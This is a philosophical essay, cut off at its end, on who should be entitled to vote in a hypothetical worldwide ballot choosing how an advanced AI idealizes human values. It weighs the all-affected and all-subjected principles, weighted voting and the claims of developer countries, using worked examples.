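# The democratic boundary problem in a global vote on how AI should idealize human values

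## A public vote on how an AI should idealize human values

One family of proposals would have an advanced AI aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A value-idealization procedure is a method for working that out so that an AI can act on the result. Several such procedures have been proposed, and they can give different answers. Suppose the public votes on which one an AI should follow. The ballot lists the procedures (the menu), and the AI follows the winner. This ratifying vote is hypothetical, but it raises the question of who should have a vote, which any real decision of this kind would also raise.

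### Why an AI might follow idealized wishes

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds problems with simpler targets than idealized values, such as people's instructions, intentions, or preferences as shown by their behaviour. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally, as happened when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A person's real intentions are a better guide, but people form foolish or harmful intentions, often because they have their facts wrong. Preferences inferred from behaviour can reflect addiction or spite. People who have lived with deprivation also often learn to want very little, and an AI that served those reduced wants would help perpetuate them.

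The main proposal for going beyond present wishes is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2004. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligent AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

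Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you judge that she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice. You have extrapolated her wish by adding one fact. CEV extends this by adding more facts, more arguments and more self-knowledge. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed might reconsider after discovering how much of the motive is bitterness towards the people who wear them.

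CEV is motivated partly by the concern that present values may be mistaken. In an example on Arbital, if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and loaded their own values into it, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and everyone since would have had to live with the result. This is a caricature of the Greeks, but the argument doesn't depend on its accuracy. A method that lets values change with knowledge and argument would have given the Greeks a way to correct their mistakes, and people today presumably need one too.

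How the AI handles disagreement matters a good deal for a vote. Under CEV, it would prevent people from being turned into paperclips (the stock example of what a badly aimed AI might do), because nearly everyone would object, however long they reflected. It would stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. On Arbital's account, a few people with a strong idealized objection can outweigh many with a weak preference, so the AI need not simply count heads. Yudkowsky proposes CEV as a target for builders who are already extremely confident that they can aim an advanced AI at something complicated, and does not recommend it for a first attempt.

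Idealizing values does not guarantee a good result. Gabriel recalls David Hume's point that full information and sound practical reasoning are compatible with any goal, including cruel ones. CEV adds moral argument and self-knowledge, yet Arbital itself takes seriously the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity, properly extrapolated, would endorse a world in which they owned artificial people as slaves. The output might also appal the people who started the procedure. The ancient Greeks, for example, might have run CEV, looked at the result and recoiled at a future without heroic deaths. A public that approves a procedure has therefore not approved its result, and may dislike it.

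### Three procedures on a menu

The sample menu of three items was invented for worked examples, though each item resembles an idea in the literature.

Under full extrapolation, the AI acts on what all individuals would want after learning and reflecting, wherever they would agree. This is the basic idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Community reflection works out what each community would value after reflecting by its own standards, then bargains between the results. A religious community would reason from its scripture, and a secular one from whatever it treats as authoritative. This approach most resembles an option that Gabriel considers, in which an AI follows the principles of justice that the surrounding society endorses. Gabriel thinks that option is limited because some societies endorse oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict with one another,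 and a global technology may not divide neatly along borders. The bargaining stage in community reflection responds to the problems of conflict and borders, but not to the problem of oppressive practices.

Light correction removes only factual mistakes from people's present preferences. It is close to Gabriel's "informed preferences", meaning what a person would want if rational and informed, but it does not correct anyone's reasoning. Like any method that starts from individual preferences, it also needs a rule for combining them. Gabriel cites the economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors, who proved that every rule for ranking outcomes from individual rankings violates at least one condition that looks mild and reasonable.

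The three options would treat the man who wants revenge differently. Suppose he believes that the rival family burned down his brother's barn. Under light correction, the AI checks that belief and sets aside his wish for revenge only if the belief is false, for example because lightning started the fire. Under community reflection, the AI works out what his clan's code of honour and the other family's code would each demand on careful examination, then bargains over the difference, perhaps settling on compensation. Under full extrapolation, the AI asks whether he would still want revenge after hearing every argument about it, and whether everyone else, equally well informed, would agree with him. If they would not, the AI does not intervene in the quarrel.

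### The case for asking the public

Gabriel argues against letting experts choose the procedure for idealizing human values. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that reasonable people will go on having different beliefs about how to live, and that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on them. He looks for a fair process, and voting is one candidate, alongside a search for principles that most cultures already accept and a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. In favour of voting, he notes that groups may decide better than individuals, that majority rule lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and that one person, one vote expresses equality. Voting can also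 confer legitimacy, because active endorsement makes a principle binding in a way that justification alone does not.

Another reason to vote on a procedure, and not directly on what the AI should do, is that people who disagree about morality might still agree on a method. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure written into it, and both would reject a figure halfway between, but they could agree on an AI that weighs the evidence properly and reaches its own conclusion. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the physicists already share a standard for judging answers, while the proposed procedures differ over that standard. Voters would therefore still have something to decide.

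Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the democratic case more sceptically. In their reconstruction, the case appeals because nobody can show which values are correct. Such a proof would give a theoretical justification for building those values into an AI. Without one, advocates hope that a political justification, in which everyone affected has a say, can take its place. Steingrüber and Baum also quote Huang, Papyshev and Wong, who warn that without a broad and inclusive process, AI systems may reflect the interests of particular groups and deepen existing inequalities.

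Some arguments for a vote concern its results. People may know their own good better than experts do. Crowds may also be better judges, and advocates usually support this claim with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, and the voters judge independently, the probability that the majority is correct approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum observe that real voters seldom meet these conditions, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. Experts could also use the theorem to support a vote among themselves. And the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made voting attractive.

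Other arguments hold that rule by experts is wrong whatever its results, because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others or lets them coerce others illegitimately. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion charge is the more promising one for advocates of democracy. Suppose that your shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of meat. Their values now limit what you can do. To turn this into a case for democracy, an advocate has to show that such limits can amount to coercion, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that rule by experts could not avoid it. But if you can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, nobody has coerced you, and experts could preserve such alternatives by making sure that many differently designed systems remain available. The democratic procedure also faces what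 Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. Any vote has rules, the rules rest on moral assumptions (that votes should count equally, for instance), and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those assumptions. Steingrüber and Baum end by favouring mixtures of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses of AI.

Their doubts carry different weight when the AI is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. People can escape coercion only if they can go elsewhere, and a single superintelligent system acting for the whole world would leave them nowhere to go. That strengthens the case for asking people first. But the bootstrapping problem gets no easier, because the rule about who may vote also needs justification.

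Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a looser idea to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023. In his "dream scenario", recorded in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, "every person on earth would come together" to deliberate about where to draw the limits on AI, in something like the US Constitutional Convention. Countries and individual users could then have their own versions within the agreed rules. Altman called the process impractical as stated and wondered what might come close to it. He also ruled out handing the job to the United Nations, arguing that OpenAI would be accountable for the system and knew more about what was coming.

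A few months later, a team from the company spent four weeks visiting 25 cities on six continents to hear from users, developers, policymakers and the public, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). The team consulted people but did not hold a vote. In November, Altman still listed who would decide on AI's limits as an open question, according to Fortune's *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (2023). He suggested "collective global supervision" for models that could one day match the output of a whole country. The New Atlantis' critical essay *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* objects that people would first have to reconcile their desires for AI, which would be hard.

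Altman was talking about limits on what AI systems may do. Gabriel, like Steingrüber and Baum, was discussing who should set the values of AI in general. The ratifying vote would go further by asking the public to choose how an AI works out what the public would want.

### The boundary problem

When Altman says "every person on earth," he answers in passing a question that political theorists have found very hard, which is who is entitled to take part in a democratic decision. This is called the boundary problem. Every account of democracy refers to a people who decide together, but a fair count of the ballots does not settle who belongs to that people, because the wrong group can also count its ballots fairly.

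The democratic theorist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the question of who makes up the people was "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers" who wrote about democracy. Arrhenius quotes the remark in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* and finds it accurate. For example, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals win the power to decide by competing for the people's vote, but left open who the people were. The legal philosopher Alf Ross measured democracy partly by the share of the people who may vote, which also takes for granted who the people are.

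The problem turns up in ordinary politics. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many thought commuters from the suburbs should have had a say. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and a stronger commitment to voting would not resolve their disagreement about who should vote.

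Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 paper gave the problem its usual name, concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to such disputes. A group has to exist before it can decide anything democratically, and a vote on who belongs to it would first require deciding who could vote. Dahl came to a similar view. Arrhenius resists this conclusion, and had already argued in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004) that the democratic tradition contains a promising answer in the all-affected principle, the view that those whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

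Someone would have to draw up a voter roll for a first worldwide vote on an AI's values, because there would be no earlier vote to take one from. A country holding an election already has the roll from its previous one, though the origins of that roll may be questionable.

### Who votes, who is idealized, who is affected

Whoever designed the vote would need to distinguish three groups. The electorate is the people, or the proxies acting for them, whose votes count in the ratifying vote. The extrapolation base is the people whose values the winning procedure idealizes. The affected people are those whose lives the outcome changes. The groups may overlap heavily, but a person can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others, so using "humanity" for all three would conflate them.

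In a hypothetical timetable, adults in the countries that build the most capable AI systems vote in year 0. In year 2, the winning procedure measures the values of everyone in the world alive at that time. The AI begins to act on the result in year 4.

- Ana, a 91-year-old citizen of one of those countries, votes and dies in year 1. She belonged to the electorate, but the procedure never reads her values and the AI never touches her life.
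- Bashir lives in a country that had no vote. The procedure includes his values in year 2, and he dies in year 3. He belongs only to the extrapolation base.
- Chloe is born in year 5. She had no vote and contributed no values, and she will live her whole life under the outcome.

The groups also differ in Yudkowsky's own proposal. CEV's extrapolation base includes everyone alive, even young children and members of uncontacted tribes, so it is wider than any group of people who could fill in a ballot. The AI would also affect people born later and might change the welfare of animals, but the base includes neither. As a safeguard against the slave-owning majority, Arbital also sketches a veto for a smaller group. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and the contributors' idealized selves would accept or reject the first result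 as a whole. No actual person votes in this scheme, but it draws the values from everyone and gives the power of approval to the contributors.

The base is as open to dispute as the electorate. A commenter beneath the Arbital article lists some alternatives to counting everyone alive equally: every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, the people who would have existed in future generations, or present people weighted by their influence in the world. A ballot could offer several of these, since each procedure on it has to specify its own base, but the organizers have to fix the electorate before anybody votes. An argument for including people in one group also doesn't automatically apply to the other. Arbital's main reasons for including an uncontacted tribe in the base are that ignoring powerless living people would be shabby and that the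 tribe will be there in the future the AI shapes. Those are reasons to count the tribe's values, but it takes a further argument to show that anyone should vote on the tribe's behalf.

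## The all-affected principle and how far it reaches

Under the all-affected principle, members of an uncontacted tribe would have a claim to a say in the ratifying vote, because an AI acting on the result would change their lives. Much of the principle's appeal comes from ordinary cases. Arrhenius notes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, though the teachers' use of hair spray might be if it damages the ozone layer. He also cites the Barsebäck nuclear power station, which stood on the Swedish coast within 40 kilometres of all of Copenhagen. Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, but the Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, and Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it.

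Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion that anyone would find, but suspected it opened Pandora's box. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because US politics affects them so much. Dahl would not dismiss the suggestion as absurd. The political theorist Robert Goodin retells the story in a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). He accepts the implication and extends it to almost everyone.

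### Goodin's route to a worldwide electorate

Goodin made the case for the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). According to an anonymous reader's notes on the article (2021), he starts, as Whelan did, from the point that a vote cannot create the first electorate, so some principle has to. If any electorate would do, democrats would have no grounds for denying that Rhodesia, where a white minority held power, was a democracy. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin adds that, on that view, it was a mistake to campaign in the name of democracy for votes for women, the working classes or Australian Aborigines.

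Most electorates consist of people who share a territory and a history. Goodin thinks this makes sense only because such people tend to affect one another. In his 2022 chapter he explains that living close together used to make people's dealings more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain, but that people now have such dealings with others far away. Where territory and interests would produce different electorates, he thinks interests should determine who votes.

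A rival view, the all-subjected principle, would give the vote to those whom a law binds or coerces. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating it as a special case of the all-affected principle. In 2007 Goodin objected that the all-subjected principle is too narrow. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it affects fishermen from other countries who work the same waters.

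None of this explains why having an interest at stake should entitle someone to a vote, when somebody else could look after that interest. Goodin (2011) answers that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, so giving them votes is usually the best way to get those interests counted. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, appeal instead to autonomy. They argue that people should direct their own lives, and that where a decision has to be collective, they should at least share in making it. Goodin's answer is awkward for a ratifying vote, since the procedures on offer exist because people often misjudge what is good for them. The autonomy argument avoids this problem because it does not require people to judge well.

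It is circular to define the people affected by a decision in the obvious way, as those its outcome affects, because the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose a town of 100 people has to choose between building a dam, which would flood a village of 150 people upstream, and repairing its old mill, which would leave the village as it is. Everyone in the town prefers the dam. If the town votes alone, the dam wins and the village is flooded, so the villagers should have had votes. If the villagers vote too, they outvote the town and the mill wins. The village is then unaffected, so the villagers had no claim to vote.

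Goodin concludes that the principle should cover everyone a decision could possibly affect. Nobody can identify the people it actually affects before the result, and the result depends on who votes. The organizers therefore take the present situation as a baseline and include anyone whose position would change under some possible result. The villagers then get votes whatever the town does.

But somebody also chose to put the dam and the mill on the ballot and to leave other options off. The town could have spent the money on a cannery that would compete with a foreign port, or sent it to a hospital on another continent. Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that a dollar or an hour of someone's time could always have gone to some other use. If every possible agenda counts, almost everybody has an interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this conclusion,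 though many people would take it as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, he concludes that ideally nearly everybody would have a vote "on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". His 2011 version counts only people whom some possible decision would probably affect, but he expects that to include nearly everyone too.

Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people whom a decision affects, voting alongside a million whom it does not. He doubts that the million would vote at random, since people often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, or on old prejudices. Even if they did, their votes would not cancel out exactly. The gap between the two sides would typically be about a thousand votes (the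 square root of a million), and the thousand people with something at stake would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. If five billion people voted at random in a worldwide vote, the typical gap would be about 70,000. That is too small to matter to a large nation, but it could outweigh the votes of an uncontacted tribe.

Goodin does not expect the whole world to vote on everything, and his second-best alternatives keep separate electorates but limit what they can do to outsiders. Each electorate might have power only over matters in which its own members have a direct interest, or globally agreed international law might ensure compensation for outsiders whose interests a decision affects. In *Global democracy* (2010), Goodin also points out that the Reform Acts, which widened the vote in Britain, came very late in the country's path to democracy. Supporters of global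 democracy need not start with a worldwide franchise either.

Lagerspetz objects to approximating Goodin's ideal. When a worldwide vote is impractical, a national vote is not necessarily the next best thing, because the objections to the worldwide vote may apply to the national one too. The ideal electorate also has no internal boundaries, so it offers no guidance on where to draw the boundaries that practice requires, which was the reason for consulting the principle.

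Goodin's alternatives to a worldwide electorate fit the ratifying vote badly. A single AI acting for the whole world would affect outsiders whoever its makers allowed to vote, so an electorate with power only over its own affairs would have nothing to vote on. Compensation would have to wait until the AI had acted, and then someone would have to judge whom it had made worse off. The procedures on the menu rest on different views about that. But a worldwide electorate looks much less strange here than it does for a small town's dam, because every procedure on the menu would affect everyone.

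### Who has a stake in a particular menu

The political theorist David Miller thinks neither of Goodin's two readings makes the principle workable. In a 2009 argument that Arrhenius quotes, Miller takes being affected to mean ending up better or worse off than before. The right electorate then depends on the outcome, as it did with the dam. Supporters of the principle could instead include everyone the decision might possibly affect, but they could be sure of avoiding this circularity only by including every human being.

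Arrhenius thinks there is a third option, which he illustrates with a case like the dam. One policy is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, and the alternative is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Miller would say that the alternative has no impact on Y, because it leaves Y where it was. Arrhenius instead compares the policies with each other, so Y has 10 units at stake and X has 5, whichever policy wins. On his account, a decision affects a person if and only if the options differ in value for her. The organizers can work that out from the options before anybody votes, which removes the circularity. The electorate also stops growing, because only the options on offer count. When it is uncertain whether a decision will affect someone's interests, Arrhenius would scale her influence to the probability that it will, which would leave most people with little or no influence over most decisions.

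The two accounts give different results for the sample menu of full extrapolation, community reflection and light correction. Dalia, a hypothetical beekeeper, wants to keep her bees, see her grandchildren and have less knee pain. These wishes rest on no factual mistakes, her community would endorse them however long it reflected, and nobody who had heard every argument would object to them. Suppose an AI following any of the three procedures would therefore cure her knees and otherwise leave her alone, and the people she cares about would fare equally well under all three.

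The AI affects Dalia a great deal, since her knees get better. But the choice between the three procedures makes no difference to her, so on Arrhenius's account she has no stake in it and no claim to a say. Goodin would give her a vote because the options might have included a procedure that idealized only the values of city dwellers, and she might then have lost her bees. The man who wants revenge on a rival family qualifies on both accounts, because the three procedures would treat his wish differently.

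If voters could also choose to have no such AI, Dalia's knees would be at stake and she would qualify to vote. A man who finds all three procedures equally dreadful would also qualify. He has no stake in a choice among only those three, so a ballot without "none of these" deprives him of both the option he wants and his vote.

Whoever draws up the menu can therefore change who qualifies. Arrhenius's definition does not remove this worry, because it applies only once there is a menu, and Dalia does have a stake in the earlier choice of what goes on it. Arrhenius can accept this, because he counts control over the agenda among the kinds of influence that a full account would have to cover. But if the choice of menu is really open, it affects nearly as many people as Goodin thought. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that who decides has to be settled together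 with what they may decide and to whom the decision applies. Goodin leaves open what people may decide and concludes that everyone should have a say, while Arrhenius fixes it and concludes that a smaller group should. For a ratifying vote, this suggests giving a very wide group a say in drafting the menu, even if Arrhenius's narrower test determines who may vote on it.

### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the idea that people have a right to a say in the decisions that importantly affect their lives. In a 1974 example, which Arrhenius quotes, four men propose marriage to a woman. Her decision matters a great deal to all four, and to anyone hoping to marry one of them. Nozick asks whether anybody would propose that the woman and the four men vote on whom she marries.

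Arrhenius agrees that the suitors should not get a vote on whom the woman marries, but he thinks this is compatible with the all-affected principle, because people can have a say without having a vote. In his view, the woman should have a veto over whom she marries. The suitors may plead their case and send flowers and poems, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop. Depending on how a decision affects people, Arrhenius would give them a vote, perhaps one that counts for more than other people's, a veto, a right to make proposals, or only a right to take part in the discussion.

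He cannot get this result just by adding up effects, because the four men's heartbreak might outweigh the woman's mild preference for staying single. Her interest in choosing for herself has to count in a special way, and some of the men's interests have to count for less than their feelings would suggest. Arrhenius says the same of what he and others call nosy preferences. Someone's disgust at what you read or do in bed may seriously harm his well-being, but it should give him no power over what you do. The man in Yudkowsky's proposal who wants green shoes outlawed has a nosy preference. Light correction would keep his wish if it rests on no factual mistake, while full extrapolation might remove it. The choice of procedure therefore matters to him, but if nosy preferences do not count, this gives him no claim to a vote.

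This flexibility makes the principle hard to refute. Arrhenius says it needs an index of relevant effects, built up from our considered judgements about cases. But if we can add a clause to the index for every counterexample, the principle will agree with our judgements because we have fitted it to them. Arrhenius claims only to have shown that the standard objections fail, and leaves most of the index for later work. Until the index exists, the principle gives firm answers only in easy cases such as the curriculum in Waco.

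Other kinds of say could still be useful in a ratifying vote. A small religious community might have a claim to a veto over how an AI idealizes its own members' values, though not over the procedure for everyone else. Someone without a vote could propose a fourth procedure or argue against the three on offer. But a right to argue is worth less when the decision is hard to reverse and the people making it live on the other side of the world. Unlike Nozick's rejected suitors, who can court someone else, people without a vote here may have no alternative.

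### How much say each person gets

Votes can also carry different weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it, with no formal power for those who have no stake. One person, one vote is then the right rule when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care about the outcome overrule people whose lives depend on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this shows less respect for people than unequal votes would.

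Suppose three people choose between full extrapolation and light correction. Emil's life would go 5 units better under light correction, while Farah's and Goran's would each go 1 unit better under full extrapolation. With equal votes, full extrapolation wins by two to one, for a total gain of 2 units. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, light correction wins by 5 to 2, for a total gain of 5 units.

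Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, under certain assumptions, a weighted vote always picks the option that serves people's interests better in total. Suppose I(x) is how well a person's interests fare under option x. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has a weight equal to the size of the difference between I(x) and I(y), and everyone is assumed to vote for the option that serves their interests better. Each vote for x then adds I(x) − I(y) to x's lead. Each vote for y subtracts I(y) − I(x), which is the same as adding I(x) − I(y). So x's lead is the sum of everyone's I(x) minus the sum of everyone's I(y), and x wins exactly when its total is higher.

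Their own version of the theorem can also give priority to people who are badly off. They apply a concave function to each person's interests before taking the difference, so a gain counts for more if the person who gets it has little. With the square root as the function, an improvement from 1 to 4 counts as much as one from 100 to 121, because each raises the square root by 1.

Weighting votes also removes a problem that equal votes can cause when the menu has three items. Three other voters might fare as follows under the sample procedures, again with invented figures.

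| | Full extrapolation | Community reflection | Light correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Ivo | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Jun | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

With equal votes, full extrapolation beats community reflection by two to one, community reflection beats light correction by two to one, and light correction beats full extrapolation by two to one. Whichever procedure the organizers choose, a majority prefers another. With weighted votes, full extrapolation beats community reflection by 6 to 3 and light correction by 9 to 4, and community reflection beats light correction by 5 to 3. This matches the order of the totals, which cannot form a cycle. The method needs a new set of weights for each pair of options, so Hana's vote weighs 5 in the first comparison, 9 in the second and 4 in the third.

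Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that organizers who can measure stakes this well still need a vote, because the weights show how much a person has at stake, not which option is better for her. In the Stockholm referendum on congestion charges, the organizers could have known that someone who drove into the city every day had more at stake than someone who never did, but not whether that driver would resent paying the charge more than she would welcome the emptier roads.

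Proportional weights do not always give proportional power. Emil's 5 votes would let him decide everything in his group of three. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention the opposite case, in which a voter with one vote faces three others with two votes each and can never change a result. In a large electorate, the difference between weight and power mostly disappears.

A more serious worry is that weighting might give power to the rich, who own more and so have more to lose. Angell and Huseby, who also favour weights, reply that the amount of money at stake is a poor measure of how much a decision affects someone's life. A few poor people who would lose the land their traditional way of life depends on may have more at stake than a billionaire protecting an investment. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. They reject a proposal by Goodin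 and Tanasoca (2014) to give everyone the same total voting power, to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. If that total covered only the ratifying vote, the result would be one person, one vote. If it covered other votes as well, people could use more of it on the AI vote, but anyone with urgent problems at home would have to give up influence over those problems to do so.

### Measuring stakes before settling what is good for people

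The organizers of a weighted vote need a way to compare what the options are worth to different people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure these stakes by how far people flourish. They think this requires a theory of justice and that strong feelings about an issue are not enough. This causes little trouble in the case of a nuclear power station, because people with very different values agree that radiation sickness is bad. But in the ratifying vote, the organizers would have to know what is good for each voter before weighting the votes, even though the voters would be choosing a method for finding that out.

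Suppose that Emil, who had 5 units at stake, belongs to a strict religious community and wants it to carry on as it is. The 5 units reflect his present wishes with any factual mistakes removed, which is the standard that light correction uses. After the reflection that full extrapolation calls for, he might care much less about the old customs and have only 1 unit at stake. If Farah and Goran still have 1 each, and all three vote as before, full extrapolation wins by 2 to 1. With these figures, each procedure wins if the organizers measure stakes by its standard. With other figures a procedure could lose by its own standard, but the organizers would still have to take a side in the dispute before they could hold a vote on it.

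They would also lose the guarantee that the winning option has the higher total. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem assumes that people vote for what serves their interests, measured in the same way as the weights. That assumption may fail if the organizers weight Emil's vote by what he would want on reflection, but he votes for what he wants now. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that many theories of justice let a person's interests depend largely on her own view of what matters to her. That helps in most votes, but in this one it would come close to adopting the standard of light correction.

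The problem affects who may vote as well as how much each vote weighs. To establish that Dalia has no stake, the organizers would need to know what an AI would do for her under each procedure, and they might have to run all three to find out. She might have a stake even if the AI treated her the same way each time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people have an interest in being recognized as autonomous moral agents and in conducting their own lives. If the AI leaves Dalia's bees alone, she may care whether it does so because she wants to keep them or because it has worked out that a wiser Dalia would want to.

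One reply is to measure stakes by a list of things that people need whatever else they value. Arrhenius mentions two candidates from the literature on justice: Rawls's primary goods, which include liberties, opportunities and income, and Amartya Sen's capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be. Such a list would be useful if the procedures differed over basic needs. Suppose an AI following community reflection would uphold a local code that forbids women to travel alone. The women would have a large stake by either measure, even if they had learned to accept the code. But the community's elders might deny that free movement belongs on the list, and community reflection and full extrapolation differ partly on whether the AI should defer to them.

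If all three procedures would keep everyone fed, safe and free, then by the list's standard nobody would have a stake in which one was chosen. People would still disagree about religion, family, honour and how far an AI should second-guess people. A list meant to be neutral leaves these things out, but they are what people would care about when they voted.

Arrhenius could answer that theorists should decide which effects count, without waiting for a vote. He remarks that no utilitarian has ever used the utilitarian principle to determine what well-being consists in. He is right that settling the matter by argument first isn't circular. But anyone who could do that would already have answered much of the question on the ballot in the ratifying vote, and Gabriel looked for a fair process because he thought no such answer would persuade everyone. A less ambitious theory might be enough. You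 can know that a woman's life is hers to run, and that this gives her a claim to a say, without knowing what would make her life go well.

The organizers might also let voters show how much they have at stake by choosing whether to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a minority of 40 per cent with a lot at stake and a majority of 60 per cent with little. If everyone in the minority votes and fewer than two thirds of the majority do, the minority wins, as it should under proportional weights. But turnout also depends on strength of feeling and on how easily people can get to the polls, so a mother with two jobs may not vote when a fanatic will.

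Equal votes are the obvious fallback, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's treatment of moral competence suggests an argument for them. People differ in how well they understand their own and others' interests, but above a basic threshold there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them, and an official low rank would hurt the people who received it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore treat everyone above the threshold equally. The organizers of a ratifying vote could reason the same way about stakes. They would give one vote to everyone who has a stake by any of the rival standards, and extra weight only to groups that have far more to lose by all of them. If an interest in recognition counts as a stake, this would include almost everyone whom Goodin would include, without appealing to agendas that nobody has proposed. But Emil would lose his extra weight, and if 5 was the right figure for his stake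 all along, Farah and Goran would outvote him for a gain of 1 each.

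## The case for and against letting developer countries decide

Giving a vote to everyone with a stake would create an enormous electorate. An electorate limited to citizens of the developer countries, those whose firms or governments build the most capable AI systems, would be much smaller. In late 2026, the United States leads and China is second. Americans are roughly 4 per cent of the world's population and Chinese people roughly 17 per cent, so about four in five people would have no vote even if both countries took part.

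Supporters of letting developer countries decide could argue that these countries' laws bind the firms that build AI. They could also point to the elections and political habits that a country already has, or to what the developer countries spend and their power to enforce the result. These arguments support different electorates, one of them much smaller than a country.

### Existing states and their borders

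A simpler reason to hold the vote within existing states is that they are already in place, and most have voter rolls and officials who know how to count ballots. Arrhenius describes a territorial state principle, which takes existing states as given and lets everyone born or living in one take part in governing it. Other ways of deciding who votes are harder to administer. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that nobody can objectively apply a functional standard of membership, such as one that depends on whom a decision affects. Officials have to turn the standard into a policy, and running that policy is itself political.

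But "developer country" is a functional standard too, since it picks out countries by what they build. Taiwanese factories use Dutch machines to make many of the chips that the leading American systems run on, and somebody would have to decide whether that makes Taiwan a developer country. The territorial principle doesn't settle this, because it covers only who takes part in governing a given state. Arrhenius objects that it gives no guidance where borders are disputed, or for groups other than states, from the family to the world community.

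He also thinks borders are morally arbitrary. Suppose the US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and expects the fallout to kill and injure several people. If it tests above the Nevada desert, the fallout will reach only Americans. If it tests beside the Mexican border, the wind will carry it only to Mexicans. If a vast majority of Americans vote in a referendum to test beside the border, the Mexicans have no democratic complaint under the territorial state principle.

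Danes had a similar grievance over the Barsebäck nuclear power station. Sweden chose the site, set the rules for maintaining the plant, and eventually decided to close it. Danes could lobby the Swedes, as Arrhenius concedes, but had no vote on any of these decisions.

A defender of the developer countries could reply that Barsebäck is the fairer comparison. The Swedish cities of Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Helsingborg also lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, so many Swedish voters had their own reasons to want it to be safe. Voters in the developer countries would likewise have to live with the AI they chose. That gives them a reason to avoid dangers everyone shares, such as an AI that goes badly wrong, but it does less to protect people in other countries whose interests differ from theirs. Under community reflection, for example, American voters might like a bargaining rule that favours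 rich communities, and people in poor communities abroad could not vote against it.

### Whom the law binds

The ratifying vote would need a law to enforce it. American law, unlike Ghanaian law, can order an American firm to build in the winning procedure. The all-subjected principle gives the vote to those whom a law binds, so it would seem to favour Americans. According to Miller, being subject to a law might matter more than being affected by it because laws backed by force shape people's lives and expose them to domination, and a vote gives them some protection. Some supporters of the principle also hope it will keep electorates close to existing ones.

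In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius test that hope by asking what makes someone subject to a law. A natural answer is that you are subject to a law if the courts could prosecute you for breaking it, however unlikely you are to break it. A Swede who never travels by car is still subject to the Swedish seat-belt law. Arrhenius points out that, by the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted.

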